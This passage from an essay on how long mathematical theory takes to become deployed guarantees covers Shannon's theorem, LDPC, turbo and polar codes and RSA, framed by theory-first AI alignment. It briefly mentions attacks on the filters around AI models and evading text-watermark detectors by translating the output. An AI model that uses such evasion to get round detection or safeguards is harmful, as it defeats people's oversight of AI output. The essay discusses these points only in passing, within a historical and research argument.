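# From mathematical theory to deployed guarantees: time lags in cryptography, coding theory and differential privacy, and what they suggest for AI alignment

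## What does it mean for a theorem to become a deployed guarantee?

Cryptography is the study of protecting messages and data against an adversary. Coding theory deals with sending data reliably over noisy channels, and differential privacy is a way of publishing statistics about a population while limiting what they reveal about any one person. In each field, mathematicians worked out what was possible before engineers could build it, and phones, web browsers and government statistics later came to depend on the results. The delay ranged from under ten years to about fifty.

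AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Most work on it is experimental: researchers train models, test them and patch what goes wrong. A minority favor theory-first alignment. Like the cryptographers, they seek a mathematical account of safe AI first, as the basis for the methods that engineers use on real models. For this plan to succeed, its results have to be in use before AI systems become so capable that nobody can correct them. It therefore matters how long theorems usually take to reach products, and cryptography, coding theory and differential privacy are the older fields where theory most clearly came first.

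### Why the clock matters

In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk for a British government workshop, Aaronson says that progress in alignment has been almost entirely empirical. A theoretical computer scientist who spent two years at OpenAI, he describes the fear that methods found by trial and error will stop working against a superintelligence, when failure would do the most harm. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes one way this could happen, in which a model does well on its training measure and then acts unsafely when the setting changes.

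*MIRI's Approach*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small American nonprofit, is an older statement of the theory-first case. MIRI chose problems that nobody could solve even if the task were far simpler. In one example, someone has a computer the size of Jupiter and wants only to fill the universe with diamond. Brute force could find models of the world that fit the computer's observations, but each model would be a black box, and nobody knew how to write a program that could look inside it and find the carbon atoms. More computing power would not have helped, because a concept was missing.

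Chess was once in the same state. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, explained how a machine could in principle play perfectly, and MIRI counts 46 years from that paper to Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion. Deep Blue's designers kept the concepts, such as the tree of possible moves, but gave up on searching every line of play, and so on playing perfectly. MIRI presents this history as encouraging because it shows people laying foundations decades before they were needed, but a 46-year lag is discouraging for anyone who needs results soon.

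In its January 2024 *Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) put policy and communications ahead of research because it had grown more pessimistic about technical alignment work succeeding in time unless policy gave it more years. In a poll of most of its researchers the previous autumn, the median estimate was nine years until artificial general intelligence. One reader replied that conceptual progress can come suddenly, as it did for Einstein, and that perhaps ten or twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment. That is a fair point about ideas, but it applies less to products, which may have to go through a standards process that special relativity did not need.

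Newer groups are trying the approach anyway. The founders of the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) include two cryptographers, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff to start it. RESI models its work on cryptography. On whether the approach is fast enough, it answers "It has to be", and adds that foundational fields can move quickly once the right people converge on the right questions, that AI tools will speed the work, and that partial results can inform current systems in the meantime. In September 2026 the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman announced a Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which will skip academic peer review when it needs to publish quickly. Tsimerman treats the work as a race against time, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*.

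To estimate how quickly a foundational field will move, a forecaster would look for a reference class, meaning a set of past cases used to estimate how a new one will go. The estimate depends on which cases are chosen. *How hard a problem is alignment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, compares alignment with engineering projects by person-years of effort and places it somewhere between the steam engine and the Apollo program. Its guess is that the work is 10 to 20 percent done and probably won't be finished in time.

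*Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023), a study of patents that cite research on human-computer interaction, quotes an average of 14.4 years across all sciences between a paper and a patent citing it, with a rise from about 8 years in the 1990s to about 15 in 2018. In human-computer interaction itself, researchers have often moved on from an idea by the time industry takes it up. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) assumes 20 years from science to technology at the frontier and another 54 for that technology to spread around the world, 74 in all. The two totals differ largely because the first measures the time to a patent citation and the second the time to worldwide use. None of these figures is specific to theorems, which is why we need to look at a narrower class, though that class is small and includes only successes.

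### Guarantees and what they assume

A guarantee is a proved statement about what a system will or will not do, given stated assumptions. Its usefulness depends heavily on whether those assumptions hold in the deployed system. MIRI describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell had a genetic algorithm design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm found a design that used tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. MIRI points out that tests on a simulated board would have missed this if the simulation left out radio. A proof that assumed the tracks could not pick up radio waves would have missed it too, because the theorem, though true, would not have applied to the real board.

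A deployed guarantee is one that people rely on in a system they use, even if it is weaker than the original theorem. It may cover only a small part of what users care about. Even a perfect cipher, for example, does not stop viruses, identity theft or denial-of-service attacks, which knock a site offline by flooding it with traffic. Schneier (2026), in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, revisits a 2010 column in which he called cryptography ill-suited to these and other major security problems of networks.

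### Limits, constructions and security proofs

Some theorems bring us closer to a working system than others. A limit or existence result shows what can or cannot be done, but doesn't supply a usable method. In 1948, for example, Shannon established the highest rate at which data can cross a noisy channel with as few errors as desired. He proved that codes approaching that rate exist, but his theorem doesn't provide a practical one. There are limit results in AI too. Aaronson notes that deciding whether any input makes a given neural network output 1 is NP-hard, so no known method solves the problem quickly in every case.

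A construction is a method together with a proof that it works. Aaronson devised one for watermarking the text of a language model. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment and then picks one at random. Aaronson's scheme keeps the probabilities but makes the pick using numbers that a secret key generates and that look random to everyone else. The quality of the text does not suffer, and whoever holds the key can later detect a statistical signal in it with more than 99.9 percent confidence. The method assumes that the model had many acceptable answers to choose from, because the signal depends on which one it picks.

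A security proof shows that any attacker who could break a scheme, within a stated model of the attacker, could be turned into a program that solves a problem assumed to be hard. Cryptographers call this argument a reduction, and it implies that if no such program exists, no such attacker exists either. Vaikuntanathan's *Cryptography and AI* lists what a reduction must specify about the adversary: what access she has, what she wants, and what counts as success. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) recounts that in the early days of modern cryptography, designers had only informal arguments, and people considered a scheme secure until somebody broke it.

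The belief at the bottom of a security proof is a hardness assumption, an unproved claim that some computational problem has no efficient solution. The RSA system, which has protected much of the web's traffic, shows what one looks like. Take two secret primes, 3 and 11, and publish their product, 33, along with the exponent 3. Anyone can now encrypt the number 4:

4³ = 64, which leaves remainder 31 on division by 33.

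To recover the message, the owner raises 31 to the power 7 and again keeps the remainder, which is 4. The 7 comes from the secret primes. *PQC in Context* (Diffie, 2026) compares the system to a race track where nobody can drive backwards, but a driver who goes forward long enough returns to the start. A lap here is (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 steps. Encrypting and then decrypting takes 3 × 7 = 21 steps, a full lap plus one, so it returns to the original number.

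Anybody can find the prime factors of 33, and from them the length of the lap. When the primes have 300 digits each, no published method finds them in reasonable time on an ordinary computer, but nobody has proved that no such method exists. Nor has anyone proved that reading RSA messages requires finding the primes, so proofs about RSA usually assume outright that the backward step is hard. That assumption is false for a large enough quantum computer, which could use Shor's algorithm to find the length of the lap in reasonable time.

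Some security proofs are only partly conditional. Vaikuntanathan presents a 2025 theorem about programs that compress pictures into short codes, so that a phone can check whether a picture resembles one on a list. Such a program should have two properties. Similar pictures should get similar codes, and an attacker should be unable to find two very different pictures whose codes nearly match, since such a pair could be used to frame an innocent person. For a simple compression method that uses a random table of numbers, the theorem bounds how far apart the codes of similar inputs can be, without any hardness assumption. The second property depends on a new conjecture, because the field's usual assumptions were not enough, and Vaikuntanathan asks the audience whether they can break it.

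A conjecture like that has withstood far fewer years of attack than factoring has, and cryptographers have little besides that record to help them decide how far to trust an assumption. AI may change the value of such a record. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, calls the assumptions behind public-key encryption shaky and warns that AI mathematics might break them. Straznickas, in *Cryptography in the age of Mildly Superhuman AI*, asks what confidence in an assumption means once attacks on it are continuous and take little effort.

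### The six milestones

An idea requires six different things before it comes into everyday use, and the people who produce them rarely work in the same place.

| Milestone | What somebody must produce | Who usually does |
|---|---|---|
| Formal definition | A mathematical statement of success, precise enough that a design can fail it | Theorists, mostly in universities |
| Proof of possibility | A proof that something can meet the definition, at whatever cost | Theorists |
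| Practical construction | A version that runs fast enough on hardware people can afford | Applied researchers in universities and company laboratories |
| First real system | Working software or equipment that people outside the research team rely on | A company, a government agency or an open-source project |
| Standard | A public specification that lets products from different makers work together | Standards bodies, with engineers from competing firms |
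| Default use | Protection that most of the intended users get without asking | Makers of phones, browsers and operating systems, or the agency that runs the service |

Alignment has not securely reached the top row. Vaikuntanathan describes a series of attacks on the filters that companies put around their models and remarks that the field still has no definition of alignment. Aaronson raises the same difficulty for theorems about checking the claims of a powerful but untrustworthy machine. These theorems apply only to statements already expressed mathematically, and he suggests that formalizing "this AI will be nice" may be 90 percent of the problem.

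The causes of delay change further down the table. Diffie traces the basic ideas of modern cryptography to al-Kindi in ninth-century Baghdad and to Alberti and others in Italy around 1500, and attributes the slow development since then to a lack of machines to do the computing. Today the machines exist, and the delay comes from replacing what people already use. The US agencies NSA and NIST, for example, have proposed systems meant to resist quantum computers, with a ten-year timeline.

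A good construction can also stall because the firm best placed to use it does not want it. OpenAI never deployed the watermark, partly because it worried that customers would leave for a rival. Google DeepMind put a very similar one into its Gemini models, but outsiders have to apply to use the detector, and Aaronson complains that Google has granted access sparingly. Even if every school had a detector, a student could evade it by asking for the essay in French and running it through a translation program.

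AI is already speeding up some of the work on proofs. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, reports that the alignment company Resolution had AI agents formalize the resolution of singularities, a known result, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The job took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 and produced about 600,000 lines of code. This kind of speed-up affects the upper rows of the table, but it doesn't give companies any more reason to deploy a watermark.

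The rows describe a typical order, and real cases depart from it. Cryptographers published RSA before they had a satisfactory formal definition of secure encryption. On RESI's account, cryptographers work out their definitions and constructions side by side. Sometimes they learn from an existing protocol what the definition should have been, and sometimes they restate a goal after a proof that it is unreachable. Some inventions are widely used without a standard, and others have a standard that few people adopt. A lag therefore means the number of years between two named milestones. Each history below ends with the dates of its milestones, so that readers can compare the cases.

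## Why did it take half a century for codes near Shannon's limit to reach everyday devices?

Coding theory reached its first two milestones in a single paper, Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). The limiting rate he established is called the channel's capacity. Until then, according to Guizzo's *Closing in on the Perfect Code* (2004), engineers had thought that the way to reduce errors was to use more power or repeat the message. Codes that came close to Shannon's limit did not reach ordinary phones until the early 2000s.

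### What Shannon proved

The simplest noisy channel carries bits and flips each one with a fixed probability f. Its capacity, in message bits per transmitted bit, is

C = 1 − H(f), where H(f) = −f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f).

H(f) measures how uncertain the receiver is about whether a given bit flipped. If the channel flips 11 percent of bits, H is 0.350 + 0.150 = 0.500, so the capacity is about one half. A sender can therefore make errors as rare as desired by transmitting slightly more than two bits for every bit of message. Sending each message bit three times and taking a majority vote requires more transmission but still gets about 3.4 percent of the message bits wrong.

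To see why, imagine sending blocks of 1,000 bits, each carrying 400 bits of message. The code is then a list of 2⁴⁰⁰ codewords, one for each possible message. Shannon's idea was to choose the codewords at random, as if by tossing a coin for every bit. The channel will flip about 110 bits in a block, and there are roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ ways for it to do so. The receiver looks for a codeword that differs from the received block in about 110 places. The true codeword does. Any other codeword is an unrelated random string, and the chance that it fits is about 2⁵⁰⁰ out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. Since there are 2⁴⁰⁰ of them, the chance that even one fits is about

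2⁴⁰⁰ × 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

This is rough, because the number of flips varies from block to block and the true margin is smaller. But the variation matters less as blocks get longer, so the chance of confusion shrinks towards zero for any rate below one half.

The calculation gives the average failure rate over all random codes. If that average is low, at least one code rarely fails, and nearly all the others do well too. But the argument doesn't identify a code that anyone could use, and Science News reported in 2005 that coding theorists liked to say almost all codes are good, except the ones they know about.

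A random code also has no pattern, so both ends would have to store the whole list. Peter Elias of MIT eased this problem in 1955 by showing that linear codes, in which every extra bit is a sum of message bits, perform just as well on average. Decoding was harder. Straightforward optimal decoding takes about 2ᵏ steps for k message bits (Costello and Forney, 2006, *Channel Coding*). With blocks of 1,000 bits at rate one half, k is 500, so the receiver has to compare about 2⁵⁰⁰ codewords, or 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. A machine that had checked a billion billion codewords every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10³⁶, and no plausible improvement in hardware would close that gap. A general shortcut is also unlikely, because decoding an arbitrary linear code is NP-complete (MacKay, 1999, *Good Error-Correcting Codes Based on Very Sparse Matrices*). The field needed codes that were random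 enough to perform well but structured enough to decode.

### What engineers used in the meantime

In the meantime, engineers used codes that fell further short of Shannon's limit. Shannon's colleague Richard Hamming had already found a code that adds three check bits to every four message bits and corrects any single error among the seven. Reed-Solomon codes, from 1960, treat groups of bits as single symbols, so a scratch that wipes out a run of neighboring bits damages only a few symbols. They flew on the Voyager probes in 1977 and went into the compact disc standard in 1980. Elias's convolutional codes compute their check bits from a window that slides along the message. The first code used in space, on a Pioneer mission in 1968, was a convolutional code.

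In the 1970s NASA standardized a concatenated code, a type David Forney introduced in 1966, with an inner convolutional code and an outer Reed-Solomon code. Costello and Forney calculate that it needed less than a fifth of the power of uncoded transmission. It was still about 2.5 decibels (dB) above the Shannon limit, where 3 dB means twice the minimum power. Guizzo puts the gap for the best codes before 1993 at about 3.5 dB.

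Shannon's theory was useful long before anyone reached his limit, but by 1971 some researchers thought the field was finished. At a workshop in Florida, Ned Weldon gave a talk remembered as "coding is dead", in which he argued that coding theorists had been cut off from reality for too long. Irwin Jacobs, who had co-founded a coding company called Linkabit, stood up at the back with an integrated circuit in his hand and said this was the future of coding. Costello and Forney think both men had a point, because the algebraic methods of the 1960s were yielding less and less, and chips became about a million times faster over the next 35 years.

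### Gallager's low-density codes

A design that could get much closer to the limit already existed. Robert Gallager had described it in his 1960 MIT doctoral thesis and then published a shorter account, *Low-Density Parity-Check Codes* (Gallager, 1962). According to MIT News, he first asked what a good decoding procedure would look like and then which codes would suit it.

A parity check is a rule that a certain set of bits must contain an even number of 1s. A table with one row per check and one column per bit defines a code. An entry is 1 if the bit belongs to the check, and a string of bits is a codeword if it satisfies every check. In a typical random table, about half the entries are 1s. Gallager also placed the 1s at random but used far fewer of them. His small example has 20 columns with three 1s each and 15 rows with four 1s each. These counts stay fixed as the code gets longer, so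 the proportion of 1s falls, which is why the codes are called low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes.

The same table can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each bit, a dot for each check, and a line wherever a bit belongs to a check. Decoding sends messages back and forth along the lines. It is easiest to follow when the channel erases bits instead of flipping them, so that the receiver knows which ones are missing. Here is a toy code with six bits and four checks:

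| Check | Bits that must contain an even number of 1s |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 1, 4, 5 |
| C | 2, 4, 6 |
| D | 3, 5, 6 |

The sender transmits 101101. Bits 1, 2 and 5 disappear on the way, leaving ? ? 1 1 ? 1.

1. In check C only bit 2 is missing. Bits 4 and 6 are both 1, so bit 2 must be 0.
2. In check D only bit 5 is missing. Bits 3 and 6 are both 1, so bit 5 must be 0.
3. Check A had two missing bits at the start and was no help. Now bit 2 is 0 and bit 3 is 1, so bit 1 must be 1.

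The decoder has recovered 101101 without comparing codewords. It would have got stuck if bits 1, 2 and 4 had been erased, because checks A, B and C would each have had two gaps. No other method would have worked either, because 011001 fits the surviving bits equally well. In a long code with random connections, erasure patterns that stop the decoder are rare as long as the channel doesn't erase too many bits. Costello and Forney mention an LDPC code of rate one half that can fill in the gaps when up to 49.55 percent of the bits are erased. The theoretical maximum is 50 percent.

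When the channel flips bits, the decoder has to work with probabilities. Take a check on four bits, and suppose the received signal gives each of the first three a 10 percent chance of being a 1. Gallager proved that if independent bits have probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on of being 1, an even number of them are 1s with probability

½ × [1 + (1 − 2P₁)(1 − 2P₂)…].

Here that comes to ½ × (1 + 0.8³) = 0.756, which is the probability that the fourth bit is 0 on the evidence of this check alone. The decoder combines this number with the signal for the fourth bit and the results from the bit's other checks, and uses the new estimate in the next round. When it passes an estimate to a check, it leaves out whatever came from that check. Forney compares the danger of counting the same evidence repeatedly to a rumor mill, in which people become sure of something because they keep hearing it from the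 same source. In a finite graph, the evidence does eventually loop back to where it started. From then on the calculation is only approximate, but Gallager argued that the effect would be small.

The work per bit in each round does not depend on the block length, so doubling the length only doubles the work per round. It also squares the number of codewords that a brute-force decoder has to check.

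Gallager calculated that one of his simplest families of codes, at rate one half, could handle a channel that flips 7 percent of bits. Shannon's limit at that rate is 11 percent. In one of his tests on IBM machines, the decoder corrected 974 of 1,000 blocks, each with 32 errors in 504 bits. He wrote that no other known method at that rate could correct so many errors with a reasonable amount of computation.

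### Why did nobody use them?

Most explanations for the neglect of LDPC codes start with the hardware. An IBM 7090 needed about a tenth of a second for each round of decoding a 500-bit block, so even measuring an error rate of one in 10,000 would have taken many hours. Gallager told Science News that MIT's biggest computer of the early 1960s was about as powerful as a 2005 cell phone. Forney has said that LDPC codes were clearly too complicated for the technology of the 1960s and 1970s.

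That explanation is convincing for the 1960s, but less so for later decades. Costello and Forney say it is "not so easy to explain" why coding theorists kept ignoring the codes until the mid-1990s. Their figures suggest that the work of decoding was no longer the main obstacle. They say the first turbo code, a near-limit design from 1993, took about as much work to decode as the NASA standard of the 1970s. If so, engineers could probably have built something similar for a space mission in the 1980s, had anyone thought of it.

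*Near Shannon Limit Performance of Low Density Parity Check Codes* (MacKay and Neal, 1996) cites Gallager for a different suggestion, that people may have assumed concatenated codes were better in practice. Forney's career is consistent with this. He invented concatenated codes and worked in the 1960s at Codex, which held the patents on LDPC codes. He told Science News he was embarrassed that "we never once seriously considered using those patents". Codex built hundreds of decoders for a simpler kind of code, but the business never grew very large, and the company left it in 1970.

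There was also a mistaken belief about what was possible. In the early 1960s the leading way to decode convolutional codes was a step-by-step search, and its expected cost becomes infinite above a certain rate, the computational cutoff rate. For a channel that flips a fraction f of the bits, this rate is

R₀ = 1 − log₂(1 + 2√(f(1 − f))).

On a channel that flips 11 percent of bits, the cutoff rate is about 0.30, well below the capacity of 0.5. MacKay recalls that many people took the cutoff rate as the practical limit for every kind of code. Gallager had already shown in his paper that this was wrong. He pointed out that at rate one half, the cutoff corresponds to a channel that flips about 4.5 percent of bits, while his decoder could handle 7 percent. The mistaken belief lasted for decades afterward.

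Part of the problem was that his evidence was weaker than his claim. He could prove only a weak bound on the errors left by his decoder, and he called one trend in his own data discouraging. Decades later he told MIT News that he'd had "a little bit of an inkling" of how good the codes were, but had also suspected they might not be good. Meanwhile, most textbooks covered only algebraic codes, whose designers tried to make the two closest codewords as different as possible, which turned out to be the wrong target for approaching capacity.

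Lack of demand is the weakest of the explanations for why the codes were neglected. Space agencies would pay a great deal for an improvement of a fraction of a decibel, and they could put as large a computer as they liked on the ground. When the Galileo probe's main antenna failed to open, around 1992, engineers reprogrammed its computers with an elaborate concatenated code that needed a specially built decoder on Earth. Demand explains more about when the codes later reached consumers.

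A few researchers did study Gallager's codes. Victor Zyablov and Mark Pinsker proved further results about them and gave a practical decoder for low rates. In 1981 Michael Tanner introduced the graph of bits and checks, generalized the decoding method and pointed out that it suited large-scale integrated circuits, because many simple operations can run in parallel. He thought such codes might well compete with convolutional ones, but hardly anyone noticed his paper. Niclas Wiberg, a doctoral student in Sweden, came across it in the mid-1990s, after deriving many of the same results himself.

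This suggests that cost kept LDPC codes out of use for perhaps the first fifteen or twenty years. After that, they stayed unused mainly because the people who knew how to build decoders were satisfied with other codes or believed nothing much better was possible.

### Turbo codes and the rediscovery

The people who changed this came from outside coding theory. Claude Berrou, a professor of chip design in Brest, started by trying to put an existing decoder on a chip. He and Alain Glavieux wondered why digital receivers didn't use feedback, as amplifiers routinely do. Their first simulations, in 1991, looked so good that Berrou kept searching for a mistake in the program. They presented the result in Geneva in 1993, in a paper with Thitimajshima titled *Near Shannon Limit Error-Correcting Coding and Decoding*.

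A turbo code uses two small convolutional encoders. The first computes check bits from the message, and the second computes check bits from the same message in a shuffled order. The receiver has two decoders, one for each set of check bits. Each decoder calculates how likely every bit is to be a 1 and passes the other only the new information it has calculated, a precaution Gallager also took. After four to ten exchanges, the decoders usually agree. The shuffle makes the code behave somewhat like a random one, while each decoder only has to handle a small, regular code.

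Berrou and Glavieux reported an error rate of one bit in 100,000 at about 0.5 dB from the limit, or 12 percent more power than the minimum. Many experts assumed they had made a 3 dB mistake, and some didn't bother to read the paper. Within a year other laboratories had reproduced the result. The inventors had found the code largely by trial and error and could not formally explain why it worked so well. Its improvement also levels off at lower error rates, because some codewords lie too close together.

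MacKay, a physicist at Cambridge, and Radford Neal in Toronto were meanwhile working on sparse random codes. They eventually realized they had reinvented Gallager's codes and his decoder. MacKay dates the rediscovery to 1995 in *MacKay Declaration*, a statement for a later patent case. Daniel Spielman, a computer scientist at MIT, independently developed similar codes.

MacKay and Neal's 1996 paper reports the measurements that Gallager could not make. They simulated codes with blocks of about 13,000 to 65,000 bits on a Gaussian channel, in which noise adds a random amount to each signal, much as it does in radio from space. The codes clearly outperformed the standard convolutional and concatenated codes and came almost as close to Shannon's limit as turbo codes. Decoding took about 800 operations per bit. The decoder detected every failure, so it never presented a wrong message as correct.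 Gérard Battail, a French researcher, had remarked that we can think of good codes and even decode them, and MacKay and Neal added that we could have done both thirty-five years earlier.

Robert McEliece, a coding theorist at Caltech, told Science News that Gallager's work lacked only one important idea, which was to let some bits take part in many more checks than others. The decoder settles those bits early and uses them to work out the rest. Michael Luby and colleagues showed in 1997 how much this irregularity helps. *The Capacity of Low-Density Parity-Check Codes Under Message-Passing Decoding* (Richardson and Urbanke, 2001) then gave a general method for calculating how much noise a given family of LDPC codes can tolerate with this kind of decoder.

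With that method Chung, Forney and colleagues (2001), in *On the design of low-density parity-check codes*, found a family whose threshold is within 0.0045 dB of the limit, or about 0.1 percent more power than the minimum. That figure was calculated for infinitely long blocks and unlimited rounds of decoding. In simulation, a somewhat simpler code came within 0.04 dB using blocks of ten million bits, which is much too long for a phone call. According to Costello and Forney, as late as 2006 researchers had proved only for the erasure channel that LDPC codes can get arbitrarily close to capacity. Engineers knew from Shannon's theorem how far they were from the limit, but they closed most of the gap by simulation, and much of the theory of the new codes came afterwards.

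### From the laboratory to phones and televisions

Adoption was quick after that. Engineers first used turbo codes mainly in satellite links, and in September 2003 the European Space Agency launched SMART-1, the first space probe to carry them. By 2004, Japan's third-generation phones used turbo codes for pictures, video and mail, but kept convolutional codes for voice calls because the repeated rounds of turbo decoding took too long. By 2005, turbo codes were in millions of phones.

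Television was the first large market for LDPC codes. Comara's *FEC and its Applictions* (2022) explains that the move to high-definition broadcasting gave satellite companies a reason to consider replacing their customers' set-top boxes. Including a new code in new boxes would cost little extra, and the resulting standard, DVB-S2, used LDPC codes. Demand did matter here, because a better code alone was not enough to make anyone replace millions of receivers.

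Patents also affected the choice between the two. Berrou and Glavieux patented turbo codes in France, the rest of Europe and the United States, and France Télécom, which had paid for much of the work, owned the rights. The original LDPC patents had expired by the time anyone wanted the codes, which Guizzo calls perhaps their biggest advantage. It's less clear whether the patents had held LDPC codes back earlier. Codex made no use of them, but there is no sign that another company asked for a license and was refused. Not every later version was free of patents. The patent at issue in Pfister's *Declaration of Henry D. Pfister*, which the US patent office granted to Caltech in 2012, covers a family of "turbo-like" codes.

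Wi-Fi then adopted LDPC codes in the 802.11n and 802.11ac standards. Mobile networks used turbo codes in 3G and 4G and replaced them in 5G. ABI Research's *5G NR Coding Schemes* (2022) reports that 5G uses LDPC codes on its data channels and the much newer polar codes on its control channels. It describes the choice as partly technical and partly political, since a company that holds patents on the winning code collects royalties from the others. Patents on refinements of LDPC codes were spread fairly evenly across the industry, so no single firm stood to gain much from them.

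| Milestone | Turbo codes | LDPC codes |
|---|---|---|
| Formal definition | 1948 (Shannon's capacity) | 1948 |
| Proof of possibility | 1948 | 1948 |
| Practical construction | 1993 | 1960 on paper, 1996 on affordable computers |
| First real system | Satellite links, by 2003 | Satellite television, about 2005 |
| Standard | Third-generation mobile, by 2004 | DVB-S2, by 2005 |
| Default use | Data on third-generation phones, about 2005 | Data on 5G phones, after the 2018 standard |

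A working code near Shannon's limit came 45 years after his proof, and it reached millions of phones about 12 years later. Gallager's codes reached satellite television about 45 years after his thesis and entered the first 5G standard after 58 years. The first space mission to use coding flew 20 years after Shannon's paper, but its code was far from the limit.

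## How did polar codes get from a 2009 proof into the 5G standard?

Polar codes took about eight years to go from a proof to a standard, compared with about 45 for LDPC codes. Erdal Arıkan, an electrical engineer at Bilkent University in Ankara, posted the proof in 2008 and published it in a journal in 2009. In November 2016 3GPP, the body that writes mobile phone standards, chose polar codes for part of 5G.

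### How polarization works

Suppose a sender has two bits, a and b, and a channel that erases each bit with probability e. The sender transmits a + b (which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ) and then b.

The receiver works out a first. This takes both transmissions, because a is the difference between them, so the attempt fails with probability

1 − (1 − e)² = 2e − e².

If the receiver has a, it can get b either directly or by subtracting a from a + b. It loses b only if both transmissions are lost, which has probability e². The trick makes a less reliable and b more reliable, while their average probability of loss is still e.

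The sender can then repeat the trick, pairing positions that are equally reliable. With e = 0.5 the numbers go like this:

| Uses of the channel | Erasure probability of each position |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.9375, 0.5625, 0.4375, 0.0625 |
| 8 | 0.996, 0.879, 0.809, 0.316, 0.684, 0.191, 0.121, 0.004 |

The positions drift towards the two extremes, which is why Arıkan called the effect polarization. The sender puts data in the good positions and a fixed value, usually 0, in the bad ones. The receiver already has the values of these "frozen" bits, so it never has to recover them. In the eight-position example, which Austin's *Transmitting Data with Polar Codes* also uses, positions 4, 6, 7 and 8 carry data and the other four are frozen. Position 4 still fails almost a third of the time, so a real code has to be much longer.

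In *Channel polarization*, Arıkan (2008) proved that longer blocks solve the problem. His theorem covers every channel that takes bits as input and whose noise affects each use independently. As the block length keeps doubling, almost all positions become nearly perfect or nearly useless. For channels whose noise affects 0 and 1 alike, the share of nearly perfect positions approaches the capacity. A sender can therefore use any rate below capacity, with a chance of error that shrinks towards zero as blocks get longer. Encoding and decoding a block of N bits each take on the order of N log N steps, or roughly 10,000 for a block of 1,024. Nobody had proved as much for LDPC codes outside the erasure channel.

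### Why the first decoder disappointed

Arıkan's bound on the chance of a block error falls slowly, as the inverse fourth root of the block length, so halving the bound takes a block 16 times as long. He and Emre Telatar soon proved a much better bound, but it also describes very long blocks. At lengths from hundreds to tens of thousands of bits, polar codes did much worse in tests than turbo or LDPC codes, and practitioners were skeptical, according to UC San Diego (2018).

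Tal and Vardy (2012), in *List Decoding of Polar Codes*, examined two possible causes of polar codes' poor performance and found that both contributed. One was Arıkan's decoder, which settles the bits one at a time and never goes back, so a wrong decision about an early bit spoils the calculation for later ones. Their replacement, first presented in 2011, keeps both possible values of each data bit. This doubles the number of candidate messages each time, so the decoder discards all but the L most likely. Copying every candidate in full would make the work grow with the square of the block length. Tal and Vardy let candidates share stored results, which reduced the work to about L times that of Arıkan's decoder.

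With a list of 32 and blocks of 2,048 bits, the new decoder performed almost as well as any decoder could with that code, except when the noise was heavy. Polar codes decoded this way still performed worse than good LDPC codes, which meant that the code itself was weak.

In their simulations, they noticed that when the decoder failed, the correct message was often on its final list, but a wrong one looked more likely. They therefore used 16 of the data positions for a checksum, a short string of bits computed from the rest of the message. The decoder now discards candidates whose checksum doesn't match and picks the likeliest of the rest. *An Adaptive Successive Cancellation List Decoder for Polar Codes* (2012) explains much of the gain. In the 2,048-bit code, the most similar codewords differ in only 16 places. Five of the six checksums tested there removed all of these closest pairs and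 raised the minimum difference to 32 places.

In simulation, the repaired code had error rates comparable to those of a slightly longer LDPC code from WiMAX, a wireless broadband standard. *LLR-based Successive Cancellation List Decoding of Polar Codes* (2014) reports the same comparison as a win for the polar code. Tal and Vardy were more careful, noting that better LDPC codes of length 2,048 existed and claiming only a slight lead over previously known codes at length 1,024, for a target of one failed block in 10,000. This was still a large improvement for a code that had not been competitive before.

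### The decision of November 2016

At the start of autumn 2016, the companies in 3GPP disagreed about how to encode 5G's main mobile broadband service. Qualcomm, Nokia, Samsung and Intel were among those that wanted LDPC codes. Ericsson, LG, Orange and NEC wanted to keep 4G's turbo codes and add LDPC codes for the highest speeds. Huawei wanted polar codes and had support from several operators, including China Mobile, Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom.

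Delegates met in Lisbon in October to choose a code for user data. They agreed that polar codes were "implementable" but had no commercial implementation, as AccelerComm's *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016) records. AccelerComm, which was arguing for turbo codes, had surveyed 156 hardware designs for polar decoders. Its *On the maturity of polar decoders* (2016) reports that none used a list size of 32, which the company considered necessary to match the rival codes, and that designs with any flexibility went no higher than 4. AccelerComm proposed dropping polar codes altogether. The same month, Huawei (2016) announced a field trial in which polar codes carried 27 gigabits per second. Both companies had an interest in the outcome, though AccelerComm's survey drew on published designs that others could check.

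The argument continued at the next meeting, in Reno, Nevada, from November 14 to 18. According to a delegate's comment on the 3G4G Blog (2016), the meeting chose LDPC codes for data and polar codes for control, in both directions, and turbo codes for neither. Signals Research's *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016), by analysts who attended, calls the result "an agreement of sorts".

Control channels carry short messages that tell a phone, for example, when to transmit and where to find its data. The split was probably the result of bargaining, but it also made technical sense. AccelerComm's strongest objections concerned data at 20 gigabits per second, where a long list requires a lot of extra computation. Control messages are so short that the extra computation is small. A Chinese blog post on Huawei's proposal, *华为主推的Polar Code提案内容*, cites the company's figure of 1.7 microseconds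 to decode an 80-bit message with a list of 32. Polar codes with a checksum also compare best with their rivals on short blocks.

### Fitting the code to real messages

The polar construction only produces blocks whose length is a power of two, but a phone network needs many lengths in between. *Design of Polar Codes in 5G New Radio* (Bioglio, Condo and Land, 2018) describes how the engineers dealt with this. If there is room to transmit 100 bits, the encoder can build a block of 128 and leave out 28, or build a block of 64 and send 36 of its bits twice.

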